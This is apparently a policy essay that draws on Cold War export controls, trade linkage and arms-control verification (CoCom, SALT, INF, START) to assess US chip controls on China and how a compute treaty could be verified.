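Smuggling therefore adds a great deal to China's computing power but has much less effect on how China compares with the United States. If officials had stopped all of it, China would have had about a third less computing power at the end of 2025, but its share of the world's total would have fallen by only about three percentage points. A few thousand smuggled chips may still be enough for a laboratory with a fixed goal, and no export control has ever been tight enough to prevent smuggling on that scale.

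Chipmaking machines are a greater danger than chips because a factory can use one machine for years to make chips that nobody has to smuggle. Buying such machines also helped the Soviet Union most, and China would probably learn more from them. The most advanced machines are so large that they are hard to smuggle, but hiring the engineers who build them is easier. A former ASML employee stole information about the company's lithography technology and returned to China. Huawei has recruited many people from ASML and its American competitors for a research centre that will build its own lithography machines.

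## Whether the Cold War moved from export denial to arms control

The West never replaced export denial with arms control during the Cold War. CoCom leaked, but it lasted from 1949 to 1994, and in that time the United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) and START I. CoCom's history is therefore not a reason for Washington to expect that it will replace denial with negotiated limits once Chinese companies get round the chip controls.

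### Both policies on one timeline

CoCom kept its lists secret, so researchers have estimated their length from interviews and from the lists that member governments published. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), gives figures up to 1976, and Raanan's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1991) gives later ones.

| Date | Export controls | Arms control |
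|---|---|---|
| 1949–52 | CoCom's list grows from 86 items to 285 | No agreed limits |
| 1954 | List falls from 265 items to 170 | No agreed limits |
| 1958 | List falls from 181 items to 118 | No agreed limits |
| 1963–68 | List back up to about 160 items | Partial test ban; Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1969 | 156 items | SALT opens in November |
| 1972 | 151 items | SALT I in May; SALT II talks open in November |
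| 1976 | 149 items; Bucy report | SALT II talks continue |
| 1979 | New US export law | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II in June |
| 1980–82 | Washington twice suspends licences for the Soviet Union; CoCom stops approving most exceptions | Senate does not ratify SALT II, but both sides pledge to observe it |
| 1985–86 | 124 items | Reagan drops the SALT II ceilings in May 1986 |
| 1987–88 | Toshiba scandal; new US law eases some controls and adds penalties | INF treaty in December 1987 |
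| 1990–91 | CoCom drops 30 of 116 categories and plans a shorter list | Bush and Gorbachev sign START I in July 1991 |
| 1994 | CoCom ends | START I enters into force in December |

CoCom made its biggest cuts to its embargo list in the 1950s, more than a decade before the superpowers agreed to limit their missiles. OTA attributes the cuts to the end of the fighting in Korea, calmer relations with Moscow and European governments' wish to trade. The 1958 cut took five months of argument, according to Time's *Cutting the List*. Foreign businessmen had complained that the embargo lost them markets and had not noticeably slowed Soviet industry.

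During détente, the thaw of the 1970s, CoCom barely shortened its list but approved many more exceptions. The exceptions were worth $19 million in 1969 and $214 million in 1977, though inflation explains part of the rise. Computers made up 63 percent of the 1977 total. The United States was usually the strictest member, but it made about half the requests for exceptions, probably because its companies sold the computers that Soviet-bloc buyers most wanted. Raanan puts the exceptions from 1971 to 1975 at $590 million, less than 1 percent of what CoCom's members exported to the countries they restricted, so nearly all of that trade was in goods that needed no exception.

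The length of CoCom's list is a crude measure, because one entry can cover every computer above a certain speed. It also hardly shows how much the list's contents changed in the 1960s, when CoCom added computers and integrated circuits at Washington's request and dropped military technology that the Soviet Union already had.

### What the Bucy report recommended

In February 1976, while diplomats were negotiating SALT II, a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments proposed a different kind of denial. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), known as the Bucy report, examined airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. In all four industries, the panel found that foreign buyers learned a great deal from people who taught them to make a product but little from the finished product itself. It ranked 17 ways of passing on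 technology, from turnkey factories, which a foreign company builds and hands over ready to run, down to trade exhibits.

The panel therefore wanted Washington to free most products and concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for design and manufacturing;
- products that came with sophisticated know-how about using or maintaining them;
- "keystone" equipment, meaning the one special machine that completes a production line when everything else in the factory is general-purpose.

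The panel put no faith in a buyer's promise of civilian use, because nobody can take know-how back after releasing it.

Four years after SALT I, the Pentagon's advisory panel was trying to make export denial work better. It wanted to preserve America's lead time, which it considered highly perishable. If the United States had made a revolutionary advance, the panel would withhold everything essential to it. If both countries were improving the same technology step by step, the panel expected the Soviet Union to narrow the gap anyway, and would allow a sale once the sale no longer gave Moscow much. The panel also wanted to strengthen CoCom, and to cut off know-how to any member that let it reach a communist country.

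Washington found it easier to add controls on know-how than to drop controls on products. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) reported that the government was still far from a list of critical technologies that it and its allies would all withhold. Critics at home thought the draft list covered too much.

### From Afghanistan to the end of CoCom

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States suspended its export licences for the Soviet Union in January 1980. When it resumed licensing that spring, it stopped asking CoCom for most exceptions and persuaded the other members to do the same. It suspended licensing again after Poland declared martial law in December 1981, this time for nearly 11 months. The strictest controls in years therefore coincided with the SALT II ceilings, which both superpowers had pledged to observe.

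American export controls moved in two directions in 1987, the year of the INF treaty. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) describes how Ronald Reagan proposed in January to loosen them so that American companies could compete with European and Japanese ones. Then news broke that Toshiba Machine had sold milling machines to the Soviet Union, and on 1 July nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The law that Reagan signed in August 1988 removed many restrictions that only the United States applied, but it also let Washington punish foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules. Multinational Monitor (1987) quotes Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, blaming the push for looser controls partly on "commercial greed". Trade competition and the Toshiba scandal explain these changes better than the INF treaty does.

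In June 1990, CoCom's members agreed to relax export controls much further, citing the changed threat from the Warsaw Pact. They dropped 30 of 116 categories, planned to drop eight more, and agreed to replace the rest with a shorter "core list" of strategic goods. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, where communist governments had fallen, could expect easier treatment if they kept Western technology from reaching restricted countries and cut intelligence ties with them. The Soviet Union still faced tougher review. If the West had been trading export denial for arms control, the Soviet Union should have received the best terms, because START I was a treaty with it.

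### Substitutes or complements

Economists would call denial and mutual limits substitutes if denial adds less to American security when limits are in force than when they are not, and complements if it adds more. Let V(D, L) be American security, where D is 1 if Washington denies technology to its rival, L is 1 if mutual limits are in force, and each is otherwise 0. Denial adds V(1,0) − V(0,0) without limits and V(1,1) − V(0,1) with them.

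CoCom restricted inputs and SALT capped launchers, so neither could replace the other. An embargo could not reduce the number of Soviet silos, and capping silos did not limit the quality of the missiles inside them.

A cap on missile numbers can make export denial more valuable. Suppose the strength of a missile force is the number of missiles multiplied by their quality, and denial lowers Soviet quality from 1 to 0.8. Without a cap, Moscow can build 2,000 missiles instead of 1,600 and be as strong as before, because 2,000 × 0.8 = 1,600. Denial costs it only the price of the extra 400 missiles. Under a cap of 1,600, its strength falls to 1,280.

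In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) shows that American officials valued the ceilings partly because they stopped Moscow from offsetting better American weapons with greater numbers. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Richard Nixon that the United States could stay ahead cheaply under SALT I because its technological capability "far outstrips the Soviet Union". Export denial helps to preserve that kind of lead.

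SALT I allowed both sides to modernise their missiles, and civilian leaders at the Pentagon feared that more accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos, according to the Department of Defense's official history *SALT II*. A ceiling on launchers could not prevent improvements in accuracy, but export controls might delay them. The Nixon administration nevertheless let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the machines probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance.

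The ceilings added less to the value of denial than the numerical example implies, because SALT limited launchers and the large Soviet missiles could each carry more warheads. START I closed much of this loophole by cutting the total weight that Soviet missiles could carry by nearly half. On this reasoning, denial should have become more valuable in 1991, just as Western governments were relaxing it. They relaxed it because they saw much less of a Soviet threat, which made both denial and arms control matter less.

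Export denial could also strain negotiations. Some French officials told OTA in the late 1970s that CoCom was "against the spirit of detente", and State Department officials sometimes wanted to ease controls to encourage Moscow to sign arms agreements. But the Soviet Union signed SALT I while CoCom's list had about 150 items, so the embargo evidently did not prevent an agreement.

A technological lead may even have made talks easier. Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions* argues that American dominance gave Washington room to pursue détente and scientific exchanges, which gave the two countries technical common ground for arms agreements. If so, export denial helped arms control to the extent that it protected the lead, but it also hindered arms control by blocking some of those exchanges.

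Export controls loosened around SALT I and START I and tightened as SALT II stalled, which is some evidence that export denial and arms control were substitutes. But the state of relations between the superpowers can explain this pattern without any trade-off between the policies. Better relations make both trade and treaties easier to defend at home, and the invasion of Afghanistan damaged both. CoCom also made large cuts to its controls in the 1950s with no arms agreement, and controls were tight in the early 1980s with missile ceilings still in place. Both periods count against the idea that one policy simply replaced the other. The argument that the two were complements rests mostly on reasoning about caps and quality, since nobody can observe how the missile ceilings would have worked without CoCom.

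### What brought about SALT

The United States wanted to limit missiles before the Soviet Union did. Lyndon Johnson raised the subject with the Soviet premier at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969*, Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought Moscow would accept American nuclear superiority because an arms race would strain the Soviet economy. But Moscow kept building, and by 1972 it had more missile silos than the United States.

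By then the superpowers had reached strategic parity, meaning that each could survive a surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return, even though their forces were not identical. The Department of Defense history says that parity was the basis for Nixon's decision to negotiate. Moscow could now accept limits without accepting inferiority, and Washington wanted to stop a Soviet build-up that showed no sign of ending. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* adds that conservatives who spoke of regaining superiority soon recoiled from the "twin obstacles of technology and cost".

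Satellites made a limit on launchers practical, because silos and missile submarines are too large to hide easily. According to Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, the Nixon administration spent much of 1969 and 1970 studying how large a violation the Soviet Union could conceal. But satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since the early 1960s, so they cannot explain why the two governments agreed when they did.

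The cost of missile defences explains much of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1967 McNamara announced a small American system, which the government justified mainly as protection against a possible Chinese attack. *SALT 1*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' site, quotes him insisting that Washington was still interested in an agreement with Moscow. Laird recognised that Congress would not pay for a large system, while the Soviet Union was making rapid progress on its own system. According to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, Nixon linked offensive missiles with missile defences, hoping to halt the growth of Soviet missile forces and restrict defences on both sides.

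The Soviet Union was not self-sufficient in electronics, so self-sufficiency was not among the causes of arms control. Soviet designers worked around weak microelectronics by building bigger missiles, whose heavier warheads made up for poor guidance. Export denial could not stop the Soviet Union from reaching parity this way. Mastanduno says in Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* that export controls can help modestly in staying ahead but will not stop a country from being a military competitor.

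### What follows for AI compute

The nearest equivalent of missile parity would be AI models of comparable ability, which China could have without making enough good chips of its own. It may already be close, since its best models trail American ones by only months, even though Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Chinese laboratories work around the shortage of good domestic chips much as Soviet designers compensated for poor guidance with heavier warheads.

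Comparable AI models would not create the same stalemate as comparable missile forces. Once each superpower could destroy the other, a few hundred extra missiles made little difference, but nobody knows whether a six-month lead in AI could be decisive. American leaders could see the same gap as parity or as a lead worth extending. If SALT is a guide, their willingness to negotiate will depend more on that judgement than on whether Huawei can supply its home market.

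Johnson's failure also suggests a risk in McGuire's proposal to widen the American lead until Beijing accepts limits. Johnson expected the economic strain of a race to bring Moscow to terms, but Moscow chose to catch up. McGuire relies on China's fear of American AI rather than on economic strain, and China may find it harder to catch up if the controls hold. But Maurer notes that the two sides agreed to the partial test ban of 1963, one of McGuire's own examples, only after the Soviet Union had caught up in atmospheric testing. This makes the ban weaker support for his proposal than it appears.

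The Cold War record is least helpful for judging how export denial would affect a compute treaty. Moscow could accept a ceiling on launchers regardless of what CoCom allowed it to buy, but a compute treaty would cap the same chips that Washington now withholds, so the effect of denial depends on where the ceiling is.

Suppose a treaty limits each country to 5 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million. If export denial keeps China well below 5 million, the treaty restrains only the United States, and Washington has little reason to sign. A ceiling of 2 million would restrain both countries. As long as China complied, Washington would no longer need export denial to keep it there, so the two policies would be substitutes.

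If China breaks out of agreed limits, export denial matters again, mainly for chipmaking machines. Washington could stop selling finished chips as soon as it discovered the breach, but machines it had already sold would keep working, at least until they needed parts or servicing. If China could make only 900,000 H100-equivalents a year, roughly Huawei's output in 2026, it would need more than two years to double a stock of 2 million. With factories that could make 5 million a year, it would need about five months.

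A compute treaty could therefore make controls on finished chips less useful and controls on the machines that make them more useful. This resembles the Bucy report's advice to lift controls on most products and restrict the means of making them. But the Defense Science Board panel behind the report made an exception for products that were militarily important in themselves. Supporters of the present controls would say AI chips belong in that class. To sell China such chips under a treaty, Washington would have to be confident that it could count them and track where they went.

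## Whether Western trade bought Soviet restraint

While CoCom withheld some technology from the Soviet Union, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger offered Soviet leaders trade, credit and other technology in return for restraint in the arms race and in regional conflicts, a policy known as linkage. Soviet leaders wanted what Nixon offered, but there is little sign that they gave up any weapons for it. Exchanging chips for Chinese limits on AI would be a similar policy.

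### The offer of 1972

State Department historians write that Nixon tied Vietnam, the Middle East, South Asia, arms control and trade to better relations with Moscow. According to *The New Balance in Asia*, he wanted to avoid a "selective détente", in which the Soviet Union benefited from better relations on some issues while being difficult on others.

Linkage could work as a direct bargain, with a licence in exchange for a concession, or slowly, by giving Soviet leaders something to lose. Nixon described the slow kind in his memoirs, which the Nixon Foundation quotes. He did not think commercial and scientific ties could prevent wars by themselves, but he expected Soviet leaders to weigh them in "a balance sheet of gains and losses" before any foreign adventure. His expectation is hard to test because nobody can count the adventures that Soviet leaders decided against.

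The United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement on 18 October 1972, five months after the Moscow summit that produced SALT I (Nixon Presidential Materials Staff, *Tape Subject Log*). The Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974) describes it as one of a series of "interrelated" arrangements. The United States would give Soviet goods most-favoured-nation treatment, meaning the same tariffs it charged more than 100 other countries. The US government's Export-Import Bank would lend the Soviet Union money to buy American goods. The Soviet Union would settle its lend-lease debt for American supplies during the Second World War. Nixon could arrange the loans himself, but only Congress could change the tariffs.

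### Gears, trucks and ball bearings

Nixon could also reward Moscow with export licences. The clearest attempt at a direct bargain involved 311 gear-cutting machines for three Soviet vehicle plants, which the United States restricted but CoCom did not. GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) recounts that Nixon refused the licences three times while his officials debated what to ask for in return. The State Department suggested approving the sale and then quietly asking Moscow to help improve conditions for American prisoners in North Vietnam. The defence secretary wanted a specific concession first. Soviet officials recognised the attempt to bargain and publicly rejected it. Nixon approved the sale anyway in May 1971, and GAO could not find his reasons in the files.

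A larger project was the Kama River truck plant, which the Soviet Union was equipping with Western machinery. Nixon approved a group of licences for it in November 1971. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger told the commerce secretary to keep sending later applications to the White House "for foreign policy reasons". In 1972 the US government licensed five advanced milling machines, the first CoCom-restricted American goods licensed for the project, after officials concluded that European companies could supply similar ones.

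The most disputed licences covered the Bryant machines for grinding precision ball bearings. Washington had revoked similar licences in 1961 because the bearings had military uses. In 1972 an interdepartmental committee unanimously recommended refusing the new licences and informed the White House just before Nixon left for Moscow. The administration reconsidered after he returned. A Commerce Department technician watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and judged them comparable. The committee then reversed its recommendation, four months after making it. GAO points out that Nixon's own policy ruled out using the availability of comparable foreign machines to justify exports that would significantly help the Soviet military. The Defense Department dropped its objection without considering whether anyone could persuade the Swiss to stop selling.

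Critics thought the sale had given the Soviet Union accurate missiles. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly wrote in *Exporting U.S. Technology* that Moscow imported 164 of the grinders and that precision bearings were essential to missile guidance. GAO confirms that officials expected the grinders to ease a Soviet military shortage of these bearings. But the Soviet Union deployed its first multiple-warhead missile in 1974, according to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), so its designers had probably settled on a guidance system before many of the grinders arrived. The grinders may have helped factories produce that system in quantity or improve later versions, though Swiss grinders might have done the same.

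### How Congress changed the terms

In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to deny normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. According to *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, Soviet leaders first offered exemptions from the tax and later set it aside. The prospect of trade therefore led to a concession, though not on weapons.

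Jackson wanted more, and in October 1974 he and Kissinger exchanged letters about future Soviet emigration practice. Under their compromise, the president could waive the amendment's restrictions if emigration improved. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, privately told Kissinger that Moscow had given no assurances about future emigration.

Senator Adlai Stevenson III, meanwhile, was angry that Moscow had cheered the Arab oil embargo during the 1973 Middle East war. His amendment capped new Export-Import Bank credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years unless Congress approved more. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Says Detente Not Over* reported that the Kremlin had expected up to $8 billion, so the cap was less than 4 percent of that figure.

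Kissinger seems to have overlooked the cap until it was almost too late. Dobrynin (1974), the Soviet ambassador, describes in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* how he complained to Kissinger about it over breakfast on 18 December. Kissinger telephoned his deputy to ask whether it was true, shouted at him for not mentioning it, and then urged President Ford to threaten a veto. Ford signed the bill. Kissinger explained at a news conference (transcript in the Ford Library) that a veto would have stopped credits for American trade with the whole world.

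Moscow's rejection of the trade agreement reached Washington on 10 January 1975, and Kissinger announced it four days later. Moscow would not let Washington make statements about Soviet emigration as a condition of trade. Kissinger thought the cap on credits had also been important. In Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*, Jackson argues that Moscow cared mainly about large credits and much less about the emigration conditions. Moscow had made concessions on emigration while it still expected the credits, which gives his view some support.

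### Whether trade helped to secure SALT I

The best evidence that trade helped is the timing. Nixon approved the gear-cutting machines in the same month that the two governments announced a breakthrough in the missile talks, which the State Department's *SALT I, 1969–1972* dates to 20 May 1971. He mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong two weeks before the 1972 summit, and Leonid Brezhnev still received him in Moscow. The Soviet government would probably have cancelled the meeting if it had nothing to gain from it. *United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979*, a State Department study from 1985, attributes the summit to American pressure, linkage and growing Soviet receptivity.

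But Brezhnev also wanted SALT itself and American acceptance of the Soviet Union as an equal. University of Virginia Press traces the breakthrough of May 1971, on which weapons the talks would cover, to a private channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin. In January 1971, Kissinger had used that channel to offer to accept a treaty on missile defences under certain conditions. GAO's account of the licence files does not connect the gear-cutting machines with the missile talks.

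Economic strain at home gave Soviet leaders another reason to negotiate. Wolfe (1971), in *Soviet Interests in SALT*, judged that this strain had helped bring them to the talks but had never been the main influence on their strategic policy. Trade probably made the summit more attractive to Moscow and may have helped dissuade Soviet leaders from cancelling it after the United States mined Haiphong harbor. There is much less evidence that the Soviet Union gave up any missiles in return for trade.

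### Whether losing the trade agreement changed Soviet arms policy

Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok in November 1974. They agreed to an equal overall ceiling for missile launchers and bombers, and a lower one for multiple-warhead missiles. Moscow dropped its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. If Soviet leaders had accepted these terms for the sake of trade, they had a good reason to reopen them when they rejected the trade agreement seven weeks later, in January.

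*From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1975) records a lunch on 15 January at which Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller welcomed a message from Brezhnev, who wanted both sides to keep working for progress in everything except trade. Four years later, SALT II kept both numerical limits set at Vladivostok.

The Soviet build-up also continued much as before. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles by the mid-1970s. It began deploying multiple warheads in 1974, while it still expected American credits, and continued after losing them. SALT I permitted this, but neither the offer of trade nor its withdrawal seems to have slowed the build-up.

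This test has a weakness, because the Soviet Union lost only part of what it had been offered. In mid-1975, months after the rejection, Washington licensed a large American computer for the Kama River foundry. Moscow could also buy from other sellers. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, a declassified report to Ford, describes Dobrynin telling the head of the American Communist Party that the Soviet Union would not "crawl or beg" for American trade and would instead expand its trade with Western Europe and Asia. The episode is therefore better evidence of how Moscow reacted to losing low tariffs and cheap American loans than of what it would have done without Western technology.

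Trade had no obvious effect on regional conflicts either. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria in the 1973 war, while the American trade benefits were still on offer, and supported Cuba's intervention in Angola in 1975, after they were gone. Kissinger blamed Congress, saying in a 1976 speech reported in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Kissinger Congress Approval of Trade Act Ex-Im Bank Law* that it had "deprived us of economic levers" and sharply reduced emigration. Jewish emigration did fall from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975. But it reached about 51,000 in 1979 under the same law, perhaps because Moscow hoped for SALT II's ratification and another chance at trade benefits.

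### Carter's and Reagan's sanctions

Jimmy Carter used export licences to punish the Soviet Union for its treatment of dissidents. In July 1978, after a Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Shcharansky to 13 years in prison and labour camps, Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the news agency TASS. He also began requiring licences for oil and gas equipment. A French company won the TASS order, and Carter's officials soon approved most of the oil equipment, including a factory for making drill bits. Shcharansky stayed in prison until 1986.

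The invasion of Afghanistan brought much broader sanctions. In January 1980 Carter stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain and suspended technology licences. Argentina and other countries sold the Soviet Union much of the grain it needed. Ronald Reagan, who had promised American farmers that he would end the embargo, lifted it in April 1981. Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan until 1989.

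Some of the punishment also came too late. In 1978 Washington licensed the transfer of technology for metal coatings that could improve military turbine engines. It revoked the licences after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but by then the American company had handed over all its technical data. GAO found that Washington revoked the licences using essentially the same information it had used to approve them.

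The Kama River truck plant caused more embarrassment. Before licensing the plant's computer, officials worked out ten safeguards against its use for weapons research. The manufacturer refused to let its staff report on how the Soviets used the machine, because it feared that Moscow would accuse them of spying. Instead, the plant's own representative would send the reports to the American embassy, and the manufacturer would countersign them. But the trucks also had military uses. Michael Mastanduno recalls in Texas National Security Review that Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in trucks from Western-built factories. Safeguards on the computer could not have prevented this, because the plant was built to make trucks.

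Reagan's pipeline sanctions over Poland, which also covered European companies, damaged relations with Europe more than they hurt the Soviet Union. European governments resented giving up contracts while American farmers sold grain to Moscow. Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November 1982, before Poland ended martial law, and the Soviet Union completed the pipeline.

### What the White House could deliver

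Nixon and Ford could grant licences without Congress, and they granted many. They could not deliver normal tariffs, and from January 1975 Ford could not deliver large loans either. State Department historians conclude that Congress, and Jackson in particular, often limited Kissinger's freedom to shape détente. Ford could not easily have won Congress over, since it had been "virtually" unanimous in passing both laws, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S.*

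The administration also saw some advantage in the failure. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Ford declines to wait a month while a senator tries to raise the credit limit to $1 billion, preferring to use the rejection to highlight his problem with Congress. Dobrynin reported to his own government that Kissinger and Rockefeller had advised Moscow not to increase emigration for the time being, because an increase would encourage the opponents of détente. He may have made the Americans sound more accommodating than they were, but Ford's remark comes from an American record.

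Punishing the Soviet Union by withholding trade depended on cooperation from American allies and neutral suppliers such as Switzerland. Polish officials told American visitors in the 1970s that they could get any equipment they really wanted despite CoCom's export controls, though perhaps at twice the price. Where other countries were willing to sell, an American refusal mainly raised the price rather than preventing the purchase.

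Kissinger knew this. In his September 1974 statement on détente, held by the Ford Library, he called the bargaining value of normal tariffs "marginal" and American credits a tiny fraction of the capital available to Moscow. That is hard to reconcile with his later complaint that Congress had taken away important levers. He did argue in 1974 that even small credits gave Washington some influence because it could control their flow, but they could hardly have bought restraint in the arms race, whatever Congress did.

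### Chips as a reward

A reward can influence a rival only if the giver can keep granting it and the rival cannot soon do without it. American loans failed the first condition once Congress capped them. American machinery often failed the second because the Soviet Union could buy similar machines from European companies.

Washington did not ask China to limit AI in exchange for the H20 and H200 licences, so they did not test whether it would. Mastanduno describes the Trump administration offering to loosen controls on software and AI if China sold the United States critical minerals and bought more soybeans. This was linkage, but it sought trade rather than limits on AI. China's response to the licences does show how little Beijing trusts such an offer. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reports that Chinese officials told data-centre operators to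 buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, while considering H200s for advanced research. He argues that Beijing expects Washington to cut off advanced chips at any time, and that a pause in the controls does not change this.

China has fewer alternatives than the Soviet Union had. Moscow could replace American loans and machines with European and Japanese ones, but no other country sells chips that match Nvidia's and that American rules don't reach. China would have to make its own, and it probably cannot match Nvidia's output this decade. Chips therefore come closer to meeting the second condition than most of what Nixon had to offer, even if Beijing sometimes prefers a shortage to dependence. The first condition is more doubtful, because Congress will be able to block chip licences if the AI Overwatch Act passes, much as Stevenson's amendment let it refuse larger loans.

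Rented computing might be a better reward than exported chips. ByteDance and Alibaba already train models on advanced American chips in data centres outside China, so they evidently want the access. Since November 2026 the larger rentals have required an American licence, which Washington could grant in return for a specific limit on AI and withdraw if China broke that limit. Washington could not take back the ball-bearing grinders or the coating data. But Beijing might offer very little for computing that Washington could switch off.

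## Whether compute limits could be verified as missile limits were

Under any agreement to limit AI compute, the United States and China would each want evidence that the other was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union could at first get such evidence easily for missile limits, because satellites could count silos. Inspectors could probably count most AI chips too, if both governments let them in. Checking what the chips compute is much harder, and the technology for doing it without exposing secrets is not ready.

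### How Washington and Moscow checked missile limits

SALT I did not use on-site inspectors. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reproduces a State Department account of "intensive research" into ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The solution was "national technical means", mainly satellites. Article V of the Interim Agreement, as printed in *1972 SALT I* (1972), barred each country from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding missiles from them.

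SALT capped launchers rather than warheads in large part because satellites could easily spot a silo but could not tell whether a missile carried one warhead or ten under its nose cone. Even whole missiles could be stored unseen in a warehouse.

SALT II partly solved the problem by using flight tests. Each side picked up the other's telemetry, the data a missile radios back in flight, and could see how many warheads it released. If a type of missile had been tested with multiple warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying them. It also banned encrypting telemetry where that would impede verification. Negotiators took years to settle such rules, and an American paper of November 1975 in the Ford Library still lists the verification of multiple-warhead missiles as unresolved. At two Soviet bases, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for multiple-warhead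 ones, and Moscow agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead silos rather than accept an inspection.

The INF treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and their locations, and inspectors checked the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left its gates, because the factory made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

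START I added regular data exchanges, recordings of telemetry and a dozen kinds of inspection. Inspectors could now choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that inspections could remove the fear of cheating that people usually blame for the rarity of arms control. Governments often refuse inspections because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war, such as where a base is weak. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to help an attacker, and sometimes no level of access does both.

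In their model, a state can try to arm secretly in each round. Let λ be the chance that the attempt succeeds and τ the chance that the other side notices an attempt that fails. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, an agreement can hold without inspectors if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

S is the value the agreement creates, which the other side can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheat is once armed than if caught and punished, and k is what the cheat gives up to try. Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 0.5. The other side must then detect at least 17 percent of failed attempts. If satellites detect 20 percent, the agreement can work without inspectors. If they detect only 5 percent, it needs inspectors, and what the inspectors learn may be worth more to their government in a war than the agreement is in peace.

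Coe and Vaynman argue that in the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. Limits on battleships worked better because spies could check them.

Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. The superpowers accepted inspections where these seemed to reveal little. The INF treaty was a favourable case, since a government loses little by showing a rival the missiles it is about to destroy. According to New Books Network (2026), Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can also make arms control possible.

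### Where AI data centres fit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the difficulty of verification depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used. They tested the idea on 24 military technologies.

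| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

AI data centres belong in the right-hand column, since the same building may serve shops, scientists and an intelligence agency. Their row depends on what a treaty limits. If it caps all AI chips, whoever uses them, inspectors do not have to separate military chips from civilian ones, which puts data centres closest to warships. If it caps training, inspectors have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on identical chips, and an operator can switch between the two quickly. That puts a training cap near the bottom right, which Vaynman and Volpe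 call the "dead zone".

A cap on chips also has a precedent in nuclear inspection, where officials track the material and ask what it is for. But chips do not emit radiation, and from a distance they look like other computer equipment.

### What inspectors could check

Two detailed studies describe how an AI treaty might work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, each meant to provide evidence even if others fail.

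In both studies, verification would begin with each country declaring where its chips are and what its large data centres do with them. Inspectors would then look for false reports, unreported work in known data centres, and hidden chips. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors caught 90 percent of false reports but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, they would have roughly a 20 percent chance of catching a careful cheat.

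| Check | What it could establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspection of data centres | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Technically possible within a year |
| Cameras and guarded exits | Whether anyone moves chips in or out | Within about two years |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train a large model together | Possible with small changes to existing equipment |
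| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether records of chip use are true | Needs a data centre that both countries trust |
| Power meters and devices that record traffic between chips | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | Technical problems unsolved |
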